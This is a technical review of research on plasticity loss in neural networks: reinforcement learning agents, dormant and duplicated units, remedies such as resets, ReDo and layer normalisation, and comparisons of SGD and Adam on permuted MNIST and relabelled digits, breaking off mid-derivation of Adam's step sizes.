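In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested whether fitting a series of targets makes a network worse at fitting new ones. They called this effect capacity loss, but they measured plasticity, meaning what a network could learn from its current weights in a fixed number of steps.

Their first experiment, which didn't involve an agent, trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Every few thousand steps, they replaced the target network with a new random one and continued training from the current weights, for 30 rounds in all. The final error rose over the rounds in small networks, but the largest networks, with around a million weights, got better at fitting new targets. They trained every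 network with Adam at a step size of 0.001, so the experiment doesn't show whether SGD would have preserved more plasticity.

They then tested three Atari agents: DQN; QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average; and Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. On five games, they saved each agent's network every million frames, then trained the saved copies to match the outputs of random networks on screens from the agent's replay buffer. In most games, later copies did modestly worse on average.

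Lyle and colleagues detected a much more dramatic failure in some agents by measuring the feature rank, which is the number of singular values of the last hidden layer's outputs that exceed a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. If all the outputs shrink together, the feature rank falls to zero, but the effective rank stays the same because it depends only on the proportions between singular values. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the feature rank collapsed in several agents, especially QR-DQN. An agent that never receives a reward trains all its outputs towards zero, which pushes the features towards zero as well. In games with frequent rewards, the feature rank did not consistently decline, even though the networks got worse at fitting random targets.

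Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), resembles L2 Init but holds on to the network's initial outputs instead of its initial weights. It attaches k extra outputs g₁, …, gₖ to the last hidden layer and adds a penalty for each input x:

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β · gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here θ₀ stands for the initial weights, and β magnifies the initial outputs. With k = 10 and β = 100, InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results on 57 Atari games, mainly on games where Rainbow had scored far below humans. In Montezuma's Revenge, a variant of DQN that had never scored a point outscored ordinary Rainbow when trained with InFeR, although it still explored by occasionally choosing random actions. InFeR slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this slowdown, which suggests that the penalty had left the smaller network too little freedom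 to fit its targets.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied how early experience can harm an agent. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and value networks from a replay buffer. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those transitions before starting normal training. The agent had still not recovered after collecting almost a million more.

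Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so they also tried nine updates per step from the start. That agent did badly too, but a freshly initialised agent given its replay buffer learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it. They called this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning.

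Their remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table shows the average score over the middle half of runs. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. SPR is an Atari agent designed to learn from little data, and DrQ learns control tasks from images.

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Interval in steps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
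|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control | all | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the replay ratio, the number of updates per environment step, was high. At a ratio of 32, they more than doubled SAC's score. Nikishin and colleagues found that also clearing the optimiser's running averages at each reset made almost no difference.

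The method depends on the replay buffer, from which the new layers can quickly recover what the old ones had learned. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance a lot. Each reset also causes a brief drop in performance, which could be unacceptable for a robot in use. Resets do more than restore plasticity, because some DrQ agents had value estimates that had grown out of control, and resets let them try again to find a stable solution. A higher score after resets is therefore weak evidence about what had gone wrong.

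### Inactive units

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Rainbow agent on a repeating cycle of five games, with 20 million frames per game, keeping its weights and replay buffer throughout. The agent did fairly well on its first visits, but on later visits to most of the games it learned more slowly and usually reached a lower score, until it stopped improving.

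Forgetting cannot explain this, because an agent that forgot each game completely but stayed plastic would climb back to its first-visit score every time. Abbas and colleagues used that first-visit score as their baseline instead of running an agent that they reset at every switch. They had only five runs because the experiments took over a month, and they present the results as showing that agents can fail this way, not that they always will.

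Milder changes had mixed effects. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, it lost plasticity in Breakout, where some variants let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, it learned faster on later visits to a variant and did better than before. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well on all variants but one.

On successive visits to the game Alien, the weights changed less and less, even though the loss remained large. The gradients shrank and fewer units were active. Rainbow normally trains with Adam, which compensates for gradients that are uniformly small. The shrinking weight changes therefore suggest that many gradients were zero, very small compared with Adam's ε, or constantly changing sign.

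Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with concatenated ReLUs (CReLUs), which have two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An input of 3 gives 3 and 0, while an input of −3 gives 0 and 3. One of the two outputs is active for any input other than zero, so some gradient can pass through. They found this helped the agent keep learning as the games changed. CReLUs also double the number of values each layer passes on, so the next layer needs more weights unless the designer makes the layers narrower.

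In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of dormant (inactive) units in DQN agents rose steadily during training. To find out why, they trained networks on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant units fell when they kept the labels fixed, but rose when they shuffled the labels during training, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

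They then trained agents on a fixed dataset of past play, so that the inputs no longer depended on the policy. Dormant units still accumulated, but their number fell when the targets were also fixed, at random values. Moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormant units in these agents, although changing inputs could still do other damage.

Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's score. At higher replay ratios, more units became dormant and scores fell. Sokar and colleagues also trained a DQN network that already had many dormant units to imitate a successful agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of dormant units, because the two networks also differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights.

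A more direct test is to revive the units. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo (Recycling Dormant neurons), checks for dormant units at regular intervals, usually with a threshold of 0.1. It reinitialises them as continual backpropagation does, with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. ReDo replaces every dormant unit and no others, whereas continual backpropagation replaces units at a fixed rate even if none are inactive.

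"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested DQN on 17 games with between 0.25 and 2 updates per step. Ordinary DQN collapsed at the higher ratios of updates to steps, whereas DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also beat periodic resets and weight decay. The experiments ran for 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million to save computing time, so they provide little evidence about very long training. Changing the activation function only mildly reduced the number of dormant units, so ReLUs were not the only cause.

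### Testing the proposed causes

By 2023, researchers had blamed loss of plasticity on large weights, low-rank weight matrices, low-rank features and inactive units. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues tested all four explanations. They trained 128 DQN agents, varying the task, the images, the optimiser and the random seed, and measured each network's plasticity with random-target probes.

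There were three types of task, each using images from either MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the first, described above, the agent earned a reward of 1 for naming the class of each image. In the second, every image had a random label, so the agent had to memorise the labels. In the third, a correct answer led to an image from the next class, a wrong answer led to an image from a random class, and only a correct answer on the last class earned a reward.

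None of the four quantities had a consistent relationship with plasticity. On CIFAR-10 images, agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity, but on MNIST images they lost slightly less. The correlation for weight rank also changed sign between the two image sets. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign depended on how the task assigned rewards.

If large weights were the sole cause of plasticity loss, agents with larger weights should have lost more plasticity regardless of the images. The reversal shows that something else had at least as much influence in some tasks. An engineer therefore can't judge a network's plasticity from the size of its weights alone.

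Lyle and colleagues go further and argue that a factor whose correlation changes direction "can be ruled out as a causal factor". This doesn't follow, because the agents differed in more than the size of their weights, and those other differences could have hidden or reversed a real effect. For example, a network with mostly dead units can't learn well, but its weights can't grow much either, because they receive hardly any gradient. Among such networks, larger weights could accompany better learning even if weight growth does harm. The correlations were also weak, so they could have changed direction by chance. A stronger test would change one quantity in otherwise identical networks, as ReDo does for inactive units, although ReDo's results concern game scores more than plasticity itself.

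### Steeper curvature and slower learning

Researchers have tuned weight initialization for decades, so any movement away from the initial weights might make a network harder to train. To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained one network with plain SGD on the MNIST version of the task. They moved a second network from the same initial weights in random directions, making each step as long as the corresponding SGD step. They then measured the curvature of the loss for training each network to change its predictions at random.

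Sharpness rose in both networks, but the largest curvatures grew much faster under SGD. The SGD network, unlike the randomly moved one, also began to show interference, where a step that reduces the error on one image increases it on another. Since plain SGD keeps no running averages, this is evidence that gradient descent can make new tasks harder to learn even without Adam.

Steps of equal length carry a network further when they point in similar directions. In a space with many dimensions, 100 random steps of length 1 end about 10 units from the start, while 100 steps in the same direction end 100 units away. The SGD network may therefore have moved much further from its initial weights, which could account for some of the difference.

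The longer a network had trained on its main task, the flatter and more erratic its learning curves on the probe tasks became. The networks were still making progress, but more slowly, whereas a network stuck in a poor local minimum would improve at first and then level off at a high loss. Some of the trained networks might have reached a low loss with more training steps, but an agent whose targets keep changing may not have time for them.

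Wider networks lost less plasticity, as in the earlier MNIST experiment. But even the largest convolutional network that could fit on a single graphics processor lost some plasticity on these simple tasks.

Lyle and colleagues then compared remedies on four types of network. Layer normalisation, resetting the last layer and encoding the targets differently all helped. Shrink and Perturb, weight decay and resetting only the optimiser did not. They tested weight decay at one weak setting and did little tuning, so the result is not strong evidence against it.

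Lyle and colleagues tested layer normalisation on Atari games by adding it after every hidden layer of a double DQN agent, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating values. They changed nothing else and trained three runs on each of 57 games. Scores improved across the benchmark, and the biggest gains were often in games where the original network had badly conditioned curvature or strong interference. They acknowledge that they can't definitively attribute the improvement to plasticity.

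These agents used RMSProp, so the experiment shows that layer normalisation can help under an adaptive optimiser, but not whether the original agents would have done better or worse with SGD.

### Several causes at once

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, from largely the same group, argues that the search for a single cause failed because several mechanisms can each damage a network on their own, so blocking one does not stop the others.

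One of them is a shift in the inputs to a layer's units. A ReLU unit dies if its input becomes negative for every example. If the input instead becomes positive for every example, the unit passes it through unchanged and no longer adds any nonlinearity to the network. The paper calls these "zombie units". Gradients still flow through them, so a count of dead units doesn't include them.

Another mechanism is weight growth. Larger weights tend to come with greater sharpness, and if some layers grow faster than others, no single step size suits them all. Large weights can also push other parts of a network, such as the attention mechanism in a language model, to a point where their outputs barely respond to further changes.

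The earlier study missed the remaining mechanism, which casts doubt on that study's explanation of its results. In the image-naming problem, the targets climb from 0 and 1 towards 99 and 100. Lyle's group suspected that the targets' size, rather than their repeated changes, caused the loss of plasticity. To test this, they trained networks on unchanging random targets plus a fixed offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32, then switched to new random targets. The larger the first offset, the worse the networks did on the new targets, whether or not these also had an offset.

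The network had used one direction in its last hidden layer to represent the offset. This direction became so dominant that the differences between inputs were tiny by comparison, which left the features badly conditioned. Layer normalisation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Having the network predict probabilities for a set of whole numbers worked better. A target of 3.7, for instance, becomes a probability of 0.3 for 3 and 0.7 for 4. The network can then represent a large value without large outputs.

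This also weakens the evidence from the 128-agent test. If large targets caused much of the damage in those agents, it is less surprising that none of the four quantities predicted it. Those quantities could still matter in networks where the main problem is different.

In the 2024 study, Lyle's group tried to block several mechanisms of plasticity loss at once. They combined layer normalisation, which keeps the inputs to units in a stable range, with L2 regularisation, which limits the growth of the weights. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with three types of network, changing the images, the labels or the size of the dataset every 75,000 steps. Accuracy tended to rise across 20 such tasks. They also tested it on wildlife-camera photographs, using a different location for each new task. Networks with both remedies reached a lower loss on later locations than networks with neither.

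The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with Adam, so Adam does not inevitably destroy plasticity. But their small step sizes of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ may also have protected them.

The combination did not carry over to Atari. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation both interfered with learning there, so Lyle's group used only layer normalisation in their main Atari experiments. It modestly improved Rainbow and a related agent, both of which already predicted probabilities instead of single values. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 50 remedies for loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning and concluded that general-purpose regularisation often works better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. The Atari results show that this does not apply to every regulariser on every problem.

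### Frozen and duplicated units

None of this explains why gradient descent doesn't repair the damage once the targets change. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that there are some configurations of weights that gradient descent cannot leave once a network is exactly in one of them, whatever the new data.

Frozen units, such as dead ReLUs, are one kind of trap. Their outputs don't respond to small changes in their inputs on any example, so their incoming weights stop changing. The proof assumes that the units stay frozen, but changes in earlier layers of a deep network can sometimes revive them.

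Duplicated units also limit what a network can learn. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they produce the same output for every input and receive the same error signal. Their gradients are therefore the same, so they remain identical after each SGD step. However long training continues, the pair can do no more than a single unit could. Joudaki and colleagues showed that the same problem arises even when the weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights between groups of units are equal.

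Adam can't separate the duplicates either if its running averages for the two units start out equal, as they do when the units are already duplicates at the start of training with Adam. It rescales each weight's gradient using that weight's past gradients, which are the same for corresponding weights in the two units, so both units take the same step.

To test the theory, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, duplicated its units to make it twice as wide, and continued training. The wider network stayed in the trap under both SGD and Adam. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, let the network escape because it affects the two copies of each unit differently. Adding noise to the gradients also let it escape, even for a single step and at only 1% of the gradient's size. This may be one reason random changes help maintain plasticity.

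The ease of escape also limits what the theory can explain. Real networks are rarely exactly in a trap, and if a tiny disturbance is enough to escape one, ordinary training noise might often free units that are only nearly identical. Dead or duplicated units became more common as training accuracy fell over 40 successive image-classification tasks, but this is again a correlation. Joudaki and colleagues leave open how stable the traps are in practice and whether a network that escapes can learn as well as a newly initialized one.

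### Noisy environments

Most of the simulated tasks in this research are predictable, while real robots have imprecise sensors and motors. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to three simulated control tasks. They trained SAC agents with layer normalisation, with resets every 200,000 steps, with both or with neither.

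They measured plasticity as the share of the initial error on a probe task that the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. If the error fell from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, plasticity would be 0.8. They set each target by adding a random amount to the network's own prediction, so that all networks started with about the same error, even if their predictions had drifted far from zero.

With noise in the observations, resets gave the best results averaged over the tasks, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. Adding layer normalisation to resets made the results worse at all three noise levels. With noise in the actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow with the noise, and adding layer normalisation improved on resets alone. Layer normalisation can therefore make results worse when added to resets, even though it is among the best-supported remedies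 on Atari.

The effect of noise on plasticity varied by task. When agents had to make a four-legged robot run, noisier observations left more of them with low plasticity, and most of the agents that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity. In an easier task with a two-legged walker, agents with noisy observations stayed more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise stopped them from settling too early on simple behaviour.

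Plasticity fell most sharply early in training, which fits the primacy bias. But in the worst case, plain SAC on the four-legged robot with the strongest observation noise, the value estimates also grew out of control and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping the value estimates stable matters more than preventing the agent from overfitting its early experience. The two problems are hard to separate because unstable value estimates produce large targets like those that damaged plasticity in the offset experiments.

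## Permuted digits: the same network trained with SGD and with Adam

Most of the Atari agents used Adam or RMSProp and had no counterpart trained with SGD, so we can learn little about the optimiser from their decline. In the most cited direct comparison, Dohare and colleagues trained the same network with SGD and with Adam on a long series of handwritten-digit tasks, and it did far worse with Adam.

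### Online Permuted MNIST

The benchmark, Online Permuted MNIST, uses 60,000 MNIST images of 28 × 28 pixels. For each task, the experimenters draw a random permutation of the 784 pixel positions and apply it to every image. The permuted images look like noise to a person, but they are no harder than the originals for a fully connected network, because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ permutations, so the number of equally difficult tasks is practically unlimited.

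The network has three hidden layers, each with 2,000 ReLU units in the main experiments, and ten outputs, one per digit. It receives one image at a time, predicts the digit and then updates its weights. The permutation changes after a single pass through the 60,000 images, with no signal to the network and no reset of its outputs. A full run has 800 tasks, or 48 million updates.

The score for a task is the percentage of the 60,000 predictions that were correct. Since the network predicts each image's label before updating on that image, a network that reaches the same accuracy later in the task scores lower. The score can't separate loss of trainability from loss of generalisation, because every image is first a test example and then a training example.

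With SGD, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. The best step size was 0.003, but the decline appeared across a wide range of step sizes. Dohare and colleagues also tried layers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units over 150 tasks. The narrowest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the widest lost some. They then varied how often the permutation changed while keeping the total at 48 million examples, from 4,800 tasks of 10,000 examples each to 48 tasks of a million each. Accuracy fell from task to task even at the slowest rate of change, so a network can lose plasticity without thousands of changes or rapid ones.

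As accuracy fell, more units died, the weights grew and the effective rank dropped. At the start of each task, Dohare and colleagues counted the units that output zero on all of 2,000 random images. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks. A new permutation could revive a dead unit in the first layer, although they argue that such a unit stays dead forever on this problem because no pixel has a negative value. The unit could have negative weights on pixels that often contain ink and positive weights on pixels near the edge that are always blank, and the permutation could move ink to the second group. But such revivals must be uncommon, because the number of dead units kept rising.

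Their effective rank differs slightly from the version defined earlier. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives proportions pₖ, and compute

erank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

This measure changes smoothly as one direction comes to dominate the others. For singular values of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, it gives about 2.5, while the threshold version gives 3.

### Seven training methods

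Dohare and colleagues tested SGD, Adam, and SGD combined with each of five other techniques, seven methods in all, on the network with 2,000 units per layer. One of the five techniques was online normalisation, a form of batch normalisation that rescales each unit's output using running statistics, so it works on one image at a time. The table summarises the results over the 800 tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Dead units | Weight size | Effective rank |
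|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | rose, then fell steadily | rose | grew | fell |
| Adam | fell drastically | rose early to about 60% | similar to SGD | fell steeply early on |
| L2 regularisation | fell less than with SGD | kept rising | stopped growing | kept falling |
| Dropout | fell more than with SGD | similar to SGD | similar to SGD | similar to SGD |
| Online normalisation | began above SGD, ended below | fewer at first, more later | grew | higher at first, lower later |
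| Shrink and Perturb | hardly fell | fewer than with SGD, but still many | stopped growing | below SGD, above L2 |
| Continual backpropagation | did not fall | almost none | stopped growing | stayed high |

They call Adam's loss of plasticity "catastrophic". Continual backpropagation, by contrast, did better than reinitialising the whole network for every task, so what the network had learned on old permutations helped it learn new ones faster.

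Adam's weights were about as large as SGD's, so weight growth can't explain the difference between the two. Dead units are a better explanation, but perhaps not a sufficient one. If every layer lost 60% of its units, each would still have 800 working ones, and much narrower networks can learn to recognise these digits. Either one layer lost nearly all its units, or the remaining units had become too similar to each other. The low effective rank also suggests such similarity.

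Effective rank doesn't reliably indicate plasticity either, since networks trained with Shrink and Perturb had a lower rank than those trained with SGD but kept nearly all their plasticity. Dropout did more harm than SGD alone but didn't stand out on any of the three measures. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity must have other causes too.

L2 regularisation kept the weights small, but the number of dead units kept rising. This fits the earlier argument that shrinking a dead unit's weights does not necessarily revive it. Both L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb helped only within a small range of settings, and outside that range they made the loss of plasticity worse.

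The poor result for online normalisation seems to conflict with the evidence for layer normalisation in Atari agents. It may matter that layer normalisation uses only the current example, whereas online normalisation uses statistics from earlier examples, which are out of date after each new permutation of the pixels.

### How fair was the comparison to Adam?

The article gives two inconsistent accounts of Adam's step size. According to one, all the methods used 0.003, the best value for SGD. According to the other, Dohare and colleagues tuned Adam's step size and left its decay rates at their defaults.

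The preprint makes it more likely that Adam's step size was tuned. Dohare and colleagues repeat there that every algorithm used a step size of 0.003, but they also tested several settings for each method and write that changing Adam's step size changed how fast its accuracy dropped. For each method except Dropout, they kept the setting with the highest average accuracy over the whole run. The simplest reading is that 0.003 applied only to the methods built on SGD, but neither text gives the step size behind the published Adam result.

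The step size matters because 0.003 is large for Adam on this network. At initialisation, a weight leading into a later hidden layer is typically about √(2/2000), or 0.03, in size, so one Adam step could move it by up to roughly a tenth of that. Even if the gradients were pure noise, the weight would move by about 0.003 × √100 = 0.03 over 100 images, and by about 0.7 over a whole task. In practice, the gradients would move many weights back, and the weights of dead units would stop changing. Still, the weights trained with Adam ended up no larger than those trained with SGD, which is a weak sign that Adam's step size was smaller than 0.003.

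If they did tune the step size, the way they chose it supports their conclusion. They picked the setting with the best average accuracy over 800 tasks, so a step size that started slowly but preserved plasticity should have been selected. The step sizes they report differed mainly in how quickly accuracy fell.

Other features of the design limit what the result can show:

- Adam ran only with the default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. For the simulated robot in the same article, Dohare and colleagues blame the mismatch between these two values for Adam's very large updates, and set both to 0.99. The comparison on digits has no such run.
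- The network trained on single images, whose gradients are much noisier than those of the batches that Adam normally receives.
- SGD had no momentum, whereas Adam has a form of it built in. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harm came from the first moment, the second moment or the two together.
- Both optimisers trained one architecture, a fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation.

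The result is still strong evidence that switching from SGD to standard Adam can turn a gradual decline into a collapse. This experiment can't show whether different decay rates would have closed the gap.

### Slowly-Changing Regression

Dohare and colleagues also compared the optimisers on Slowly-Changing Regression, the small problem in which one input bit flips every 10,000 examples. A run takes 15 minutes on a single processor core, so they could repeat each setting 100 times.

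Fifteen of the input bits change slowly in this way. The others are random for every example, except for one that is always 1. A fixed network with 100 hidden units produces the targets. Its weights are all +1 or −1, and each hidden unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold of

θᵢ = 0.7n − Sᵢ

where n is the number of inputs and Sᵢ is the number of negative weights. Adding Sᵢ to the weighted sum gives the number of bits that match the unit's pattern, with a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. So each unit detects whether more than 70% of the bits match a fixed random pattern.

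The learning network, with its five hidden units, can't reproduce this function. It can only approximate the function for the current values of the slow bits and adjust the approximation after each flip. About 300 flips occur in 3 million examples.

Error under SGD rose at every step size. The rise was smallest for some of the alternatives to ReLU, such as ELU, which curves smoothly towards a negative limit instead of cutting off at zero. Adam was usually worse than SGD across the activation functions, several of which can't produce dead units in the strict sense, so dead ReLUs are unlikely to be the only reason for Adam's poor results.

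In the preprint, Dohare and colleagues report that continual backpropagation overcame the loss of plasticity for all six activation functions, with Adam as well as with SGD.

The problem may also be weaker evidence of damage from slow change than it seems. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing Plasticity Through Utility Scores*, Lenkšas (2025) came closer to the published results after replacing the single flips with a fresh random draw of all 15 slow bits. This suggests that the loss of plasticity is easier to reproduce when the changes are large. Lenkšas trained only with SGD, so the result doesn't show how Adam would perform.

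### Keeping plasticity with Adam

Adam did much better in other work on shuffled images. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, a network trained with Adam and no special method for preserving plasticity lost only about 10% of its test accuracy over 100 permuted-character tasks. With L2 regularisation, Shrink and Perturb or ReDo, it kept most of its plasticity.

This is the same kind of shift that badly hurt Adam's performance in the seven-method comparison. But this network had layer normalisation, trained in batches with repeated passes through the data, and faced an eighth as many tasks. Its step size was 0.0001, the best of four that the experimenters tried. They also measured accuracy on separate test images, so a network that learned more slowly but reached the same final accuracy would not have scored lower. Any of these differences might explain the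 milder result, and without a matching SGD run we can't tell whether Adam still harmed the network.

L2 Init, a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values, is another remedy for loss of plasticity on permuted digits, one of the five task sequences Kumar and colleagues used. Judging by the update rules, it should revive dead units faster with Adam than with SGD. Each SGD step multiplies the distance between a dead unit's incoming weight and its initial value by 1 − 2αλ. With a step size α of 0.003 and a penalty strength λ of 0.01, halving that distance takes about 11,600 steps, or a fifth of a digit task.

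Adam divides the penalty's gradient by its own recent size. Once the gradients from when the unit was active have decayed out of the second moment, the weight moves back at close to α per step, almost regardless of λ. With α = 0.001, a weight 0.1 from its initial value would cover half the distance in roughly 70 steps. This assumes that Adam processes the penalty together with the loss, and that the penalty's gradient is much larger than ε. The calculation covers a single idle unit, not the penalty's effect on units that are still learning.

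Changing the activation function can also help a network trained with Adam. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* compares 11 functions in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, first with all the classes together and then with classes added in stages. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. Randomised leaky ReLU draws this slope at random during training. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh flattens at both ends. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for five of the functions.

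| Activation function | All classes together (%) | Classes in stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised leaky ReLU | 73.7 | 33.0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 72.0 | 28.6 |
| Tanh | 66.5 | 26.4 |
| ReLU | 72.1 | 24.4 |
| GELU | 72.5 | 20.9 |

ReLU, GELU and the leaky functions were within two points of each other when all the classes were available, but up to 12 points apart when the classes came in stages. The scores in the second column probably reflect forgetting as well as loss of plasticity.

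The best slopes for negative inputs were between 0.6 and 0.9, far steeper than 0.01, a common default for leaky ReLU. About 45% of units became inactive as the slope approached zero. Few units were inactive as it approached 1, but sharpness rose in sudden spikes. A steep slope also makes the network closer to linear.

To test recovery from a sudden change, the experimenters multiplied the inputs to all units by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch in every ten. This can push units into flat regions of the activation function, where almost no gradient gets through. With sigmoid and tanh units, which are flat at both ends, the network failed to recover in about half of the runs, compared with 13% for the leaky functions. The study therefore proposes a function that keeps a constant slope α for very negative inputs and removes the kink at zero:

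f(x) = αx + (1 − α) · x · σ(cx/p)

Here σ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and c and p set the width of the transition. The function is close to x for large positive x and close to αx for large negative x.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* lists deep Fourier features among the effective designs. These features pass each unit's input through both a sine and a cosine. Wherever one is flat, the other is at its steepest, so the unit always has a gradient.

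### Abrupt and gradual change

The permuted digits switch tasks abruptly, from one image to the next. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tests how much of the loss of plasticity comes from this abruptness. It uses Adam to train all its networks.

The clearest results come from 5,120 MNIST images that received new random labels for every task. With abrupt switches, the training accuracy of a four-layer network with layer normalisation fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. To make the change gradual, the experimenters inserted 50 intermediate stages between tasks, which moved the targets from the old labels to a uniform distribution and then to the new labels. If an image's label changes from 3 to 7, the target a quarter of the way through the transition gives 3 a probability of 55% and every other digit 5%. Halfway through, all ten digits have 10%, and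 at three quarters 7 has 55%.

For shuffled pixels, a second method averages the old and new versions of each image. A third method, which also works for text, mixes examples from the two tasks and gradually raises the share of examples from the new task.

Gradual change preserved most of the networks' plasticity on both images and text, and using more intermediate stages worked better. A single stage helped somewhat, while 50 stages kept accuracy on the relabelled digits nearly perfect, with a minor decline after task 35. Networks trained with more stages also had lower sharpness and fewer dormant units.

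The study offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose the weights θ are near a minimum θ\* of a loss f, and a small change in the task turns the loss into g(θ) = f(Wθ), where W is a matrix close to the identity. The minimum then moves only slightly, to W⁻¹θ\*. If the old weights are still in the valley around the new minimum, gradient descent with a small enough step size will reach it, and can do so again after each further small change.

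The argument covers plain gradient descent in a smooth, bowl-shaped valley, but the experiments used Adam. It also assumes that each new loss is a slightly distorted copy of the old one. This poorly describes random relabelling, because small adjustments to the weights generally can't turn a good fit to the old labels into an equally good fit to the new ones.

The benefit may have other explanations. The intermediate stages may give the network more training time per task than an abrupt switch does, but the study does not make this clear. Passing through uniform labels may itself help, because it trains the network to give up its old answers before it learns new ones, much as Shrink and Perturb makes a network less confident. The contribution of the gradual path could be measured by comparison with a network that jumps straight to uniform labels, trains on them for as long as the 50 stages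 take, and then jumps to the new labels.

The results suggest that benchmarks with abrupt switches overstate how much plasticity a system would lose if its data drifted slowly. Such benchmarks are more relevant to a robot that moves to a new building, or to a value network whose targets all jump when the target network refreshes. In the digit experiments with SGD, using a million examples per task made the switches less frequent and did not prevent the decline, but each switch was still complete and immediate rather than gradual.

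Abrupt task switches may be especially damaging with Adam because its second-moment estimate takes time to adjust to the new gradients. On the digits, this adjustment takes at most a few thousand of each task's 60,000 images, but units that die during it may stay dead for much longer. Dohare and colleagues counted dead units only at the start of each task, so their measurements can't show whether units in the Adam-trained network died just after a switch or later in the task.

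## Re-randomised labels: why Adam takes oversized steps after an abrupt change

Lyle and colleagues had already studied how Adam responds to an abrupt switch in a simpler task than the permuted digits, one in which only the labels change.

### Memorising random labels

A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units was trained to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images. After a fixed number of updates, the same images received new random labels, and training continued from the current weights. Random labels have no pattern, so each new set is as hard as the last for a newly initialised network to memorise.

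The experiment used Adam with a step size of 0.001, decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, and an ε of 10⁻⁹. Training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units died, and the network did no better than a trivial solution on labels that a newly initialised network could memorise perfectly.

They then lowered β2 from 0.999 to 0.9 and added a constant of 10⁻³ to v̂ inside the square root. With these settings the network did not collapse. Because they changed both at once, the experiment can't show which change was needed, although Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, credit the lower β2.

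The added constant may explain much of this result. Its square root is about 0.03, so Adam's denominator can't fall below that. The network has about 1.9 million weights, so if its full gradient had a length of 1, a typical weight's gradient would be about 0.0007, and the constant would be much larger than v̂. Adam would then divide every gradient by practically the same number, which would turn it into SGD with momentum at a step size of about 0.03.

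Either way, the experiment compares two versions of Adam and does not include SGD. It is good evidence that Adam's default settings can ruin a network after a few label changes, and that other settings can prevent this. Later researchers have sometimes read it more broadly. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* cites it as one reason for choosing Adam, which it says is known to make loss of plasticity worse, as a "stress test".

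### How large the steps become

A network that has memorised its labels makes tiny errors. If it gives each correct label a probability of 99.9%, the error on that output is 0.001. After a redraw, about nine in ten images have a different label, and the error on the new label's output is close to 1. The gradients can therefore grow several hundredfold from one update to the next.

Ellis and colleagues worked out how Adam responds. They assume that a weight's gradient has been constant for a long time, then becomes k times as large and stays there. Take the old gradient to be 1. After n updates with the new gradient, the old gradients have a share of β1ⁿ in the first moment and the new ones have the rest:

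m = β1ⁿ + k(1 − β1ⁿ)

The second moment averages squares, so k becomes k²:

v = β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ)

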